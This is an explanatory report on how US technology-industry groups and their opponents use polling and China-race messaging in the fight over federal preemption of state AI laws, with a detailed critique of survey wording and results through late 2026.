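# Industry polling and messaging that frame US AI policy as a race with China

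## Who promotes the China message and what they want from Congress

Since 2025, American technology companies and their investors have paid for polls, advertising and election campaigns that present AI policy as a race between the United States and China. They ask Congress to replace state AI laws, such as those in California, New York and Colorado, with one national set of rules. Overriding state laws with a federal law is called preemption, and most of the dispute is about how much of it Congress should allow and what should replace the state laws. Groups that want stricter rules have their own funding and polls, which find large majorities for safety rules even if they slow AI development somewhat, and both sides say the public agrees with them.

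### The organisations

The main group on the industry side is Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The group's launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

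Two political strategists run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the new group hoped to repeat Fairshake's success in the 2024 elections, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. The group backs candidates of both parties, through one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big) and another for Republicans (American Mission).

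Reports differ on how much Leading the Future has raised. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that, after the first quarter of 2026, the group put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million. Leading the Future itself received $25 million that quarter, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, an NPR report from June, gave a figure of just over $75 million. Part of the gap between the two totals probably comes from the affiliates, since not all of them have to report their donors.

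Build American AI, the network's advocacy nonprofit, is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which means it may run issue advertising and need not name its donors. Nathan Leamer, a former Targeted Victory vice president, runs the group. Axios reports in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that the super PAC spends on elections, while the nonprofit buys ads for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states.

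TechNet, a trade association of senior technology executives, commissions polls, including one from June 2025 in which about three quarters of voters preferred a single national policy. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up its own super PAC in 2025 for state elections. According to OODA Loop's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, a company spokesperson justified it by saying that the 1,100 state technology proposals that year could hurt the US in the AI race with China.

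The message predates all of this spending. Between February and June 2024, the American Edge Project, an advocacy nonprofit, spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation. One ad called such regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, which drew on Meta's advertising archive. The ads did not identify the bills they opposed.

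It is fair to call American Edge "Meta-funded", though less of its funding is documented than the label suggests. Facebook said in 2020 that it was contributing to the group. The group's first tax filing shows a single donation of $4 million, and Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* inferred from this that Facebook was the only funder. The next year's filing shows $34 million from an unnamed donor, which a person who works with the group told CNBC was also Facebook. Those two sums make up the $38 million that Transformer attributes to Meta. Nobody has publicly identified the source of another $47.5 million that the group received in the 2021–22 fiscal year.

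### The argument

The groups' messaging begins with what the country could lose. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote when Leading the Future launched that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with the country's economic strength and national security. American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, made much the same argument a year earlier, citing a $1.4 trillion Chinese plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader.

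Industry groups argue that state laws slow American companies down. In TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), chief executive Linda Moore counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year, many with "incompatible rules and requirements". The groups call this a "patchwork" in nearly every statement they make.

Promoters of the China message also argue that China gains if American companies slow down. Leading the Future's mission statement commits it to opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and the people who support those policies. Some in Congress have adopted the same reasoning. A Senate Commerce Committee document warns that the country may lose its dominance in AI to China unless Congress acts soon to prevent a patchwork.

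This is why the industry groups want a "national framework", their term for a single federal set of AI rules. In a May 2026 statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Vlasto described a framework that creates jobs, "wins the race against China" and protects children, users and communities. The term "national framework" doesn't specify how strict the rules would be.

The groups' argument depends most on the claim that state laws weaken the US against China, and that claim has the least support. Moore's figure counts bills introduced, and most bills never become law. Neither her statement nor Leading the Future's launch announcement estimates what it would cost to comply with the bills that pass, or how much that cost would shrink the American lead. Conflicting rules are plausibly expensive, especially for small companies, but whether they are expensive enough to matter against a rival the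 size of China is an empirical question that the groups treat as settled.

Someone could object to differing state laws without wanting lenient federal rules, since a strict federal law would also make the rules uniform. The China framing, meaning wording that presents a policy choice as a matter of staying ahead of China or losing to it, favours leniency because, on that view, any rule that slows American developers weakens national security.

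### Preemption from 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 the House passed the first big attempt to stop states from making their own AI regulations, a ten-year ban in a budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban came with no federal rules to replace state ones. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The industry and its allies tried again within months. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and Republicans in Congress planned to attach preemption to a must-pass spending bill. Leading the Future timed a $10 million campaign to coincide with this push. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* reported that Build American AI would run television, digital and social media ads and organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in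 the first week. Leamer said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, a claim that rests on polls.

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman then running for Congress, responded to the campaign on the day it began. He agreed that the country should eventually have a federal standard, but objected that the proposal would stop the states from acting before the federal government had solved the problem.

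Congress did not pass preemption, so the White House acted on its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

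The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied each time. Its main legal argument is that neither a president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. The courts have not settled this question. Colorado seemed likely to provide a test, because both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over its law, but the state replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026 before any judge ruled.

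Bills in Congress have moved away from what the industry groups asked for. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, was fairly narrow. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it would not have affected general laws, protections for minors or rules for businesses that use AI.

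A Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. In return, it would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A national framework can therefore be much stricter than the one the White House asked for in March.

In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. Two more bills came out in the following weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, said in July that overriding state laws would be the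 foundation of anything his party did on AI, but Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws. A federal law that set only minimum standards would not give the industry the uniformity it wants, because California or New York could still impose stricter ones.

### Does Leading the Future oppose state laws?

In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. That law requires the largest AI developers to write safety protocols for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

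The example is complicated because Leading the Future also spent about $8 million against Bores, who co-sponsored the act. CNBC's explanation is that there were in effect two RAISE Acts. Bores had pushed for a more aggressive version, but before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to accept weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, and Leading the Future supported the result. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) adds that industry lobbyists, arguing that state laws should match, negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to California's. It also says the sponsors won back some stronger requirements on reporting serious incidents.

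Critics think the call for uniform rules is really a call for weak regulation. When Leading the Future launched, the journalist Shakeel Hashim said its aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) repeats the line. Axios says more neutrally that the group's backers are pushing for rapid development and lighter regulation.

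New York doesn't settle this, because the final law was both milder than the first version and closer to California's, so a group that wanted either weaker rules or more uniform ones would have preferred it. The 2025 moratorium is better evidence. It would have produced uniformity by blocking state rules without replacing them, and two of the companies closest to Leading the Future supported it. That supports the critics' view, at least of the funders in 2025. It does not show that the funders would oppose every federal rule now, and Vlasto says some national regulation is urgent.

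### The rival network

Public First is the main organised opposition, and it also gets money from the AI industry. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its advocacy nonprofit, Public First Action, which is tied to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. A spokesman told CNBC that the gift can be spent only on educating the public about AI policy. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. It does not publish its donors, although Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

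Anthropic said at the time that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to groups opposing regulation. Molly White, an independent researcher and industry critic, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. Both could be true, so a safety group's funders may have a commercial interest in poll results, just as TechNet's members do.

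The two networks are closer on preemption than their advertising implies. Public First Action has fought attempts to override state laws, yet Carson calls preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington first produces a comprehensive federal approach. Public First also takes up competition with China. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, some of its earliest ads supported Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. Such restrictions are also a way to stay ahead of China, by slowing it down without loosening the rules at home.

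### How wording affects a poll

All of these groups appeal to what voters want, but poll results depend a good deal on how pollsters ask. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), 76% prefer a national policy and 24% prefer state ones, with nobody undecided. A forced choice between two answers, with no "don't know" option, counts people with no opinion as supporters of one side or the other. Those voters had also just learned about AI development laws, and what people hear right before a question can move their answers. The wording of the question itself can also move them. NetChoice's *Voters Want Candidates to Focus on Advancing U.S. Competitiveness* reports that 90% of voters were concerned when American Edge asked, before the 2024 election, whether they worried that China could gain a lasting technology advantage, "costing millions of American jobs". Someone who cared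 only about the jobs would have given the same answer as someone who cared about China.

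## What industry-aligned polls asked and found

The claim that voters want one national set of AI rules comes mainly from two surveys that the polling firm Morning Consult ran for TechNet in 2025. Both are industry-aligned polls, meaning polls funded by technology companies, their trade associations or groups backed by tech investors. Such funding doesn't make a result wrong, and TechNet published both questionnaires in full, so anyone can compare the headlines with the questions.

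### TechNet's two surveys

Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters online on June 3 and 4, 2025, and another 1,978 from November 22 to 24. Both surveys asked general questions about the country, President Trump and AI tools before asking about China. In the June survey, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 47% thought the United States was leading the AI race and 26% thought China was. Morning Consult then asked how concerning it was that "adversaries of the United States, like China, could be winning the race". In response, 38% said very concerning and 32% said somewhat concerning, which add up to the 70% that TechNet reports. In the November survey, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the combined figure was 69%.

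Soon afterwards, the pollsters asked the main question, which was whether voters would prefer, "even if neither is exactly right", a single national development policy for AI or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Voters then heard a series of claims about state laws and answered the question again at the end. Support for the national policy rose from 71% to 76% in the June survey and from 71% to 75% in the November survey.

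One question told voters that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and asked how concerned they were that "this fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to beat adversaries like China. In both surveys, 67% were very or somewhat concerned. Large majorities also agreed with the other arguments for a national standard. In June, 68% agreed that a national standard would give startups a chance to compete with bigger companies, and 73% thought one nationwide set of rules was more likely than fifty sets to create American AI jobs.

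These results favor the industry. They barely changed in five months, while preemption became a much more prominent fight, and they were similar in both parties. TechNet (2025) reports that 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats chose the national policy in November. Voters also preferred Congress to the president as the source of AI policy, by 49% to 17%.

The questionnaire leans one way, though. In June, Morning Consult asked voters to agree or disagree with seven statements, all of which favoured national standards or easier development, or opposed a role for the states. The only argument for state action was that "federal regulation is too slow". Morning Consult presented this as something some people think, then asked only how worried voters were about startups.

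TechNet also claims a little more than its questions support. It says 69% of voters agreed in June that a patchwork of state laws would "entrench big AI developers". Voters had agreed only that fifty changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. In November TechNet reported that 68% thought state and local authorities shouldn't set security standards for AI. The question was about "national security standards", and it is much easier to agree that state and local authorities shouldn't set those.

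### The Cicero Institute's poll

The Cicero Institute, a policy think tank in Austin, Texas, paid for and published a poll a few months before TechNet's first. Its connection to the industry is Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir. Lonsdale's website says he and his wife founded the institute in 2018, and Cicero Institute's *Joe Lonsdale* lists him as chairman of the board. He also backs Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched six months after the poll. NOTUS (2026) reports that Lonsdale Enterprises contributed $250,000 to the super PAC's Republican affiliate, American Mission.

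The polling firm Cor Strategies surveyed 1,170 likely voters in February 2025 through live calls, automated calls and online panels. Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) gives the full results. Of those surveyed, 45% said it was very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 28% said it was somewhat important. Asked whether they would generally prefer more or less government regulation of AI, 57% chose more and 7% chose less, while 15% wanted no change and 21% were unsure. Among Republicans, 51% chose more and 9% chose less.

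The institute's briefing for policymakers, *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* (Buhajla, 2025), does not include that question. Its section on regulation is headed "Voters Want AI Regulations That Are Smart, Not Overreaching". The briefing reports that 57% of voters thought either that it should be easier for companies to develop AI for national security (34%) or that things should stay as they are (23%). A reader would conclude that 57% of voters were content with the rules or wanted fewer, when 57% had answered the general question by saying they wanted more.

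The briefing overstates other results too. It describes 72% of voters as "hopeful" about AI, a total that matches the full results only if it includes the 32% who called themselves "nervous". It also says "virtually no one" opposes an independent advisory council on AI law, but 18% opposed one and only 44% were in favour.

The institute could still defend part of its reading. The general question came right after three about impersonation, child pornography and foreign theft of personal data, which probably raised support for regulation. Voters were also friendlier to AI when a question mentioned a useful purpose. Half wanted to make it easier for companies to develop AI that helps find cures for rare diseases, and only 10% wanted to make it harder. A voter can want both more rules for AI as a whole and fewer obstacles for medical research, so this result supports exemptions for particular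 uses better than light rules in general.

Leading the Future and Build American AI seem to have published no issue poll of their own. The network is known for polling on candidates, so when Leamer spoke of "broad public demand" for a uniform policy, the published evidence came from other groups' surveys. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, reported in *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026) that 80% of likely voters agreed that US national security is stronger when the world's leading technology is American. It reported no results on AI regulation from that poll.

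### How much Americans care about leading

Independent surveys support the part of the industry's case about American leadership. The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 and asked them to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost the same, at 72% and 38%.

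Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm for US leadership in AI. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30 (56% against 26%).

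RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% differ mostly because they count different ranges of answers. The shares giving the strongest answers are similar. In RAND's poll, 37% gave a 10, while 38% told TechNet that China possibly winning was very concerning, 43% told Pew that leading was at least very important, and 45% told Cicero it was very important. Roughly two in five Americans therefore care a lot about the race, and about another third care somewhat. The industry's figures of around 70% are accurate, but nearly half of the people they count chose the milder answer.

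RAND also found that people more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after it controlled for sex, age and education. They were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND interprets this as a sign that fear of a Chinese lead comes from general views about China, while the wish for an American lead has more to do with the technology's promise. If so, the two parts of the China message appeal to voters for different reasons.

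Pew and TechNet got very different results when they asked which country was ahead. In Pew's survey, 12% said the US was more advanced than China, 36% said China was, 18% called the two equal and 33% weren't sure. In TechNet's poll seven months earlier, 48% said the US was ahead and 25% said China was. Because Pew surveyed all adults and offered "equally advanced" as an answer, it is hard to say how much of the difference, if any, reflects a change in opinion. People who think the US is behind might be more receptive to the China message, or they might conclude that the existing approach isn't working.

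None of these questions mentions a trade-off, so the answers show that Americans would like the US to lead but reveal little about what they would give up for it. Separate polls have tested that by asking people to weigh safety against speed.

### National rules and light rules

TechNet's main question has no "don't know" option, but the national policy would probably have led even with one. Just before that question, Morning Consult asked the June respondents whether a single national standard was important, and 22% had no opinion. If all of those 22% also had no view on the main question and chose the national policy only because they had to pick something, it would still lead 49% to 29% without them.

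The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania got a similar result with a more neutral question. It asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% said federal, 15% said state and 33% weren't sure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among those who chose a side, 78% chose the federal government, almost exactly TechNet's figure. Cicero's poll found a much closer split, with 36% saying the federal government was better suited to develop AI regulations and 32% saying the states were. TechNet is probably right that more voters favor the federal government than the states, although about a third of people express no preference when a poll gives them that option.

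TechNet did not ask how strict the single national policy should be. Voters who want the government to test every powerful model before release and voters who want Congress to forbid regulation altogether can both choose "a single national development policy". The poll counts both groups as supporters of the industry's position, even though the industry would oppose a law requiring those tests.

Annenberg did ask about strictness, and 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% of respondents said it had done too much, so at most 8 points of the 52% who want federal leadership can come from people who hold that view. Another 26% thought the amount of regulation was about right, when the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. Industry groups could reasonably count this minority as content with light rules.

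### Polls on blocking state laws

Respondents can also prefer federal leadership without wanting Congress to cancel what states have done. Opponents of preemption have polled on whether Congress should do that, with their own choices of wording.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that campaigns against preemption, surveyed voters with the polling firm YouGov in November 2025. Its *Poll* asked whether they supported or opposed using "a military spending bill" to stop state regulation of AI. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in the same month. One question in its *National AI Toplines* (2025) offered a choice between a single federal standard that states could not add to and a federal minimum that they could.

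| Poll | What respondents chose between or judged | National policy, federal lead or blocking states | State policy, state lead or keeping state powers | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Federal or state lead on regulation | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Cicero Institute, February 2025 | Which level is better suited to regulate | 36% | 32% | 32% |
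| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Single standard with no state additions, or federal minimum plus state additions | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

The TechNet and Demand Progress surveys took place within four days of each other, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Both answer options in the Demand Progress survey included a national standard, and together they drew 87%. TechNet didn't offer the option that 53% chose in the Demand Progress survey, which was national rules with additional state rules. Voters who held that view had to choose between one national policy and fifty separate ones, and many presumably chose the national one.

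Wanting Congress to regulate AI is compatible with wanting to keep state AI laws. The federal minimum wage, for example, applies everywhere, and states may set a higher one. A voter might want Congress to act because AI companies operate nationally, and also want to keep California's law in case Congress does little or takes years. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports a May 2025 poll of 1,022 voters. In that poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

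TechNet's respondents also seem to have had in mind a national policy that leaves states some room. In both surveys, 70% agreed with a statement that companies working in several states need national standards, and that such standards could still let each state deal with its own residents' concerns. The statement joins two claims, so the result doesn't show which one people supported. But voters had been told, before the final question, that a national policy would leave their state some room.

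The opponents' polls also have weaknesses. A voter might dislike attaching AI policy to a military bill without having a strong view on preemption. The military bill can't fully explain the opposition, because Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* had found 55% against and 18% in favour when it asked 763 voters about the ten-year ban in June. Still, opposition looks weaker on a plainly worded question. YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults in November whether they would support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, and no two of the five answers together drew more than half of respondents. The three-to-one margin probably comes partly from the wording, or from surveying voters instead of all adults.

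Republican opinion is also more divided than the opponents suggest. The Institute for Family Studies wrote of majorities "across parties", yet 43% of Trump voters opposed the provision, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. In Demand Progress's poll, Republicans preferred the single standard with no state additions by 46% to 38%. Common Sense Media used wording as leading as any in TechNet's survey. It asked whether "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", and 81% agreed.

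### The industry's reply

Supporters of preemption say polls like these describe a policy they aren't asking for. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, and its allies told Congress in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that they wanted a "targeted" approach that would temporarily override certain state laws while Congress developed a lasting national framework. Leading the Future's Vlasto told Axios that the framework should be "strong and smart". TechNet's members want uniform rules, which a federal minimum with state additions wouldn't provide.

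The complaint about wording is partly fair. The Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media asked voters about blocking state laws and offered no replacement for them, but in 2025 that accurately described the ten-year ban. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an analysis from the foreign policy think tank, notes that Congress doesn't usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that differences among state laws alone don't typically justify preemption.

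Demand Progress came closer to testing the industry's actual offer. It asked whether blocking state laws would make sense if a federal standard required large AI companies to be transparent. Overall, 56% said states should still be able to add rules, while 31% said a federal standard would justify stopping them. Republicans were nearly evenly split, at 44% to 40%. The 1,468 people who answered saw this question at the very end of the poll, after several questions that described preemption as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed. That order may have made Democrats more likely to side with the states and Republicans less likely to.

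Critics doubt that a federal replacement for state AI laws would amount to much. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, said the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Voters' view of the exchange probably depends on how strict the federal law is, and a transparency requirement is a fairly modest substitute for state laws. None of these polls asked about a federal law that overrides the states and also lets the government block unsafe models, as the Senate draft of September 2026 would have done.

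## Polls that make voters choose between safety rules and a lead over China

Some pollsters have asked trade-off questions, which make people choose between two goods, such as safety rules and speed. Most people choose the rules. They usually still do when the question mentions China, but the share who do then ranges from about four in five to short of a majority.

### When the cost is slower development

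Gallup asked the best of these questions in 2025, in a nationally representative survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% supported keeping the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

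The question is fairer than most. Both answers included a drawback, respondents could say they were unsure, and a closer result would have better suited the sponsor's mission. The word "maintain" is its weak point, because Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind and the US had no comprehensive federal AI law to maintain. Some respondents may have been thinking mostly of data privacy.

Gallup and the same partner surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI remained low, but gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed.

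Two other polls used looser wording and got similar numbers. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly and accept mistakes (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)). In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 80% chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation, as did 77% of Republicans, while 19% chose innovation (Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)). Few people would say they are against the public interest or in favour of mistakes, so these two results are less informative than Gallup's.

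### When the question mentions China or world leadership

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more cautious AI development, ran an early poll of this kind in late June 2024, surveying 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter worried about China could easily choose it.

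In a second question, which named China, half of voters said the US should use its advantage, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted the US to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The safety option was attractive partly because it assumed that the US could stop every country, including China.

The most quoted result comes from Fox News (2025), which asked 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, what the top priority for US policy on AI development should be. Of the two answers offered, 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

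The communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters a similar question on June 19–22, 2026, without naming China. Of those voters, 25% said the country needed to move fast on AI to "lead the world and secure its benefits", 68% said it needed to move carefully to understand and manage the risks, and 7% weren't sure. Republicans favoured moving carefully by 62% to 33%, and Democrats by 73% to 19%.

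Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked more directly about falling behind China in its survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the American lead to China. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority may be large or narrow. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than didn't.

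Politico's polls produced the closest results. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (May 2026) described a choice between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

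In a September Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents as a whole were divided on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). These answers are consistent if people expect other countries to build dangerous AI anyway, because an American slowdown would then give up the lead without removing the danger.

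### Why the majority varies so much

| Poll | Stated cost of choosing safety | Chose safety | Chose speed or a lead | Republicans choosing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 79% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | None | 80% | 19% | A majority |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | None | 68% | 25% | 62% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Potentially the lead over China | A majority | Not published | More for than against |
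| Politico, May 2026 (Trump voters only) | China develops faster | 54% non-MAGA, 42% MAGA | 42% of MAGA voters | See previous columns |
| Politico, September 2026 | Potentially falling behind | Split | Split | Not published |

The industry has a good objection to the Fox News question. People who choose "careful development" don't have to accept that China will catch up, or that anything else will be lost, and hardly anyone is against being careful. The answer also doesn't commit them to any particular rule, so someone who thinks companies should test their own products, with no new laws, could choose it. The same objection applies to the Narrative Strategies question and, to a lesser extent, the AI Policy Institute's first question from 2024.

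Gallup's question did include a drawback, slower development, but many people may not have seen it as one. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People who think so give up nothing by accepting slower development, and may even see it as a benefit. Losing a lead to China is a more convincing drawback, since even people who want AI to slow down may not want that.

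It probably also matters whether a question presents China's lead as a danger or only as a lost race. For *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), the conservative group America's New Majority Project polled 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 with a company founded by Newt Gingrich, the former Republican House speaker. The group first told respondents that slowing AI at home could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader. It then asked whether China becoming the leader or rapid development in the US was the greater risk to the safety of the American people. China was the answer for 43%, rapid US development for 36%, and 22% didn't know. This question presented both options as safety risks, while the Fox News question mentioned risks only as a reason for careful development.

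That poll shouldn't count as evidence that voters oppose rules, because they can think China's lead is the greater danger and still want limits on American companies. Half of the respondents preferred limits when asked immediately afterwards.

Whether the loss was certain or only possible seems to explain less. Change Research and Politico's September poll both described a possible loss, but Change Research found a majority for safety and Politico found a split. That difference is probably better explained by what people were choosing. Change Research asked about stricter rules, which might not slow anyone down much, whereas Politico asked about slowing down itself. Certainty may still matter, since people would probably accept a possible loss more readily than a definite one, and MAGA voters split evenly on a question in which China does develop faster.

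### Party and age

The 42–42 split in Politico's May poll describes only the MAGA group of Trump voters. Among all Trump voters, the share choosing safety must lie between that group's 42% and the 54% of the rest. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Republicans chose rules over speed, which is at least 25 points higher. In the Narrative Strategies poll, 62% of Republicans chose care over leading the world.

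Some of the drop may have other causes. Trump voters and Republicans are overlapping but different groups, and a year of political argument about AI passed between the two surveys. No pollster tested these questions by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups, so it is impossible to say how many of the 25 points come from mentioning China. Still, Pew Research Center found that Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership, so a threat to that leadership probably had some effect on them.

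MAGA voters split evenly on the China question, but only 13% of all Trump voters told Politico that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters largely reject the idea that no regulation is best. He also thought they wanted moderate outcomes and didn't want to shut AI development down.

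The age gap reversed between the two polls. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, 88% of voters aged 65 and over favored protecting the public over promoting innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In the December poll, where the alternative was a lead over China, the older group was more likely to favor speed, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). The overall result was about 80% to 19% in both polls, so the reversal isn't visible in the totals.

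The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project shows the same reversal within one sample. When the question did not mention China, 34% of Generation Z and 14% of baby boomers and older people wanted AI development to go as quickly as possible. When it did, 49% of the older group and 23% of Generation Z called a Chinese lead the greater risk. Older voters seem to want strong rules for AI in general and to worry more than younger ones about China getting ahead. The subgroups are small, but two pollsters found the same pattern.

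### Polls that ask about priorities

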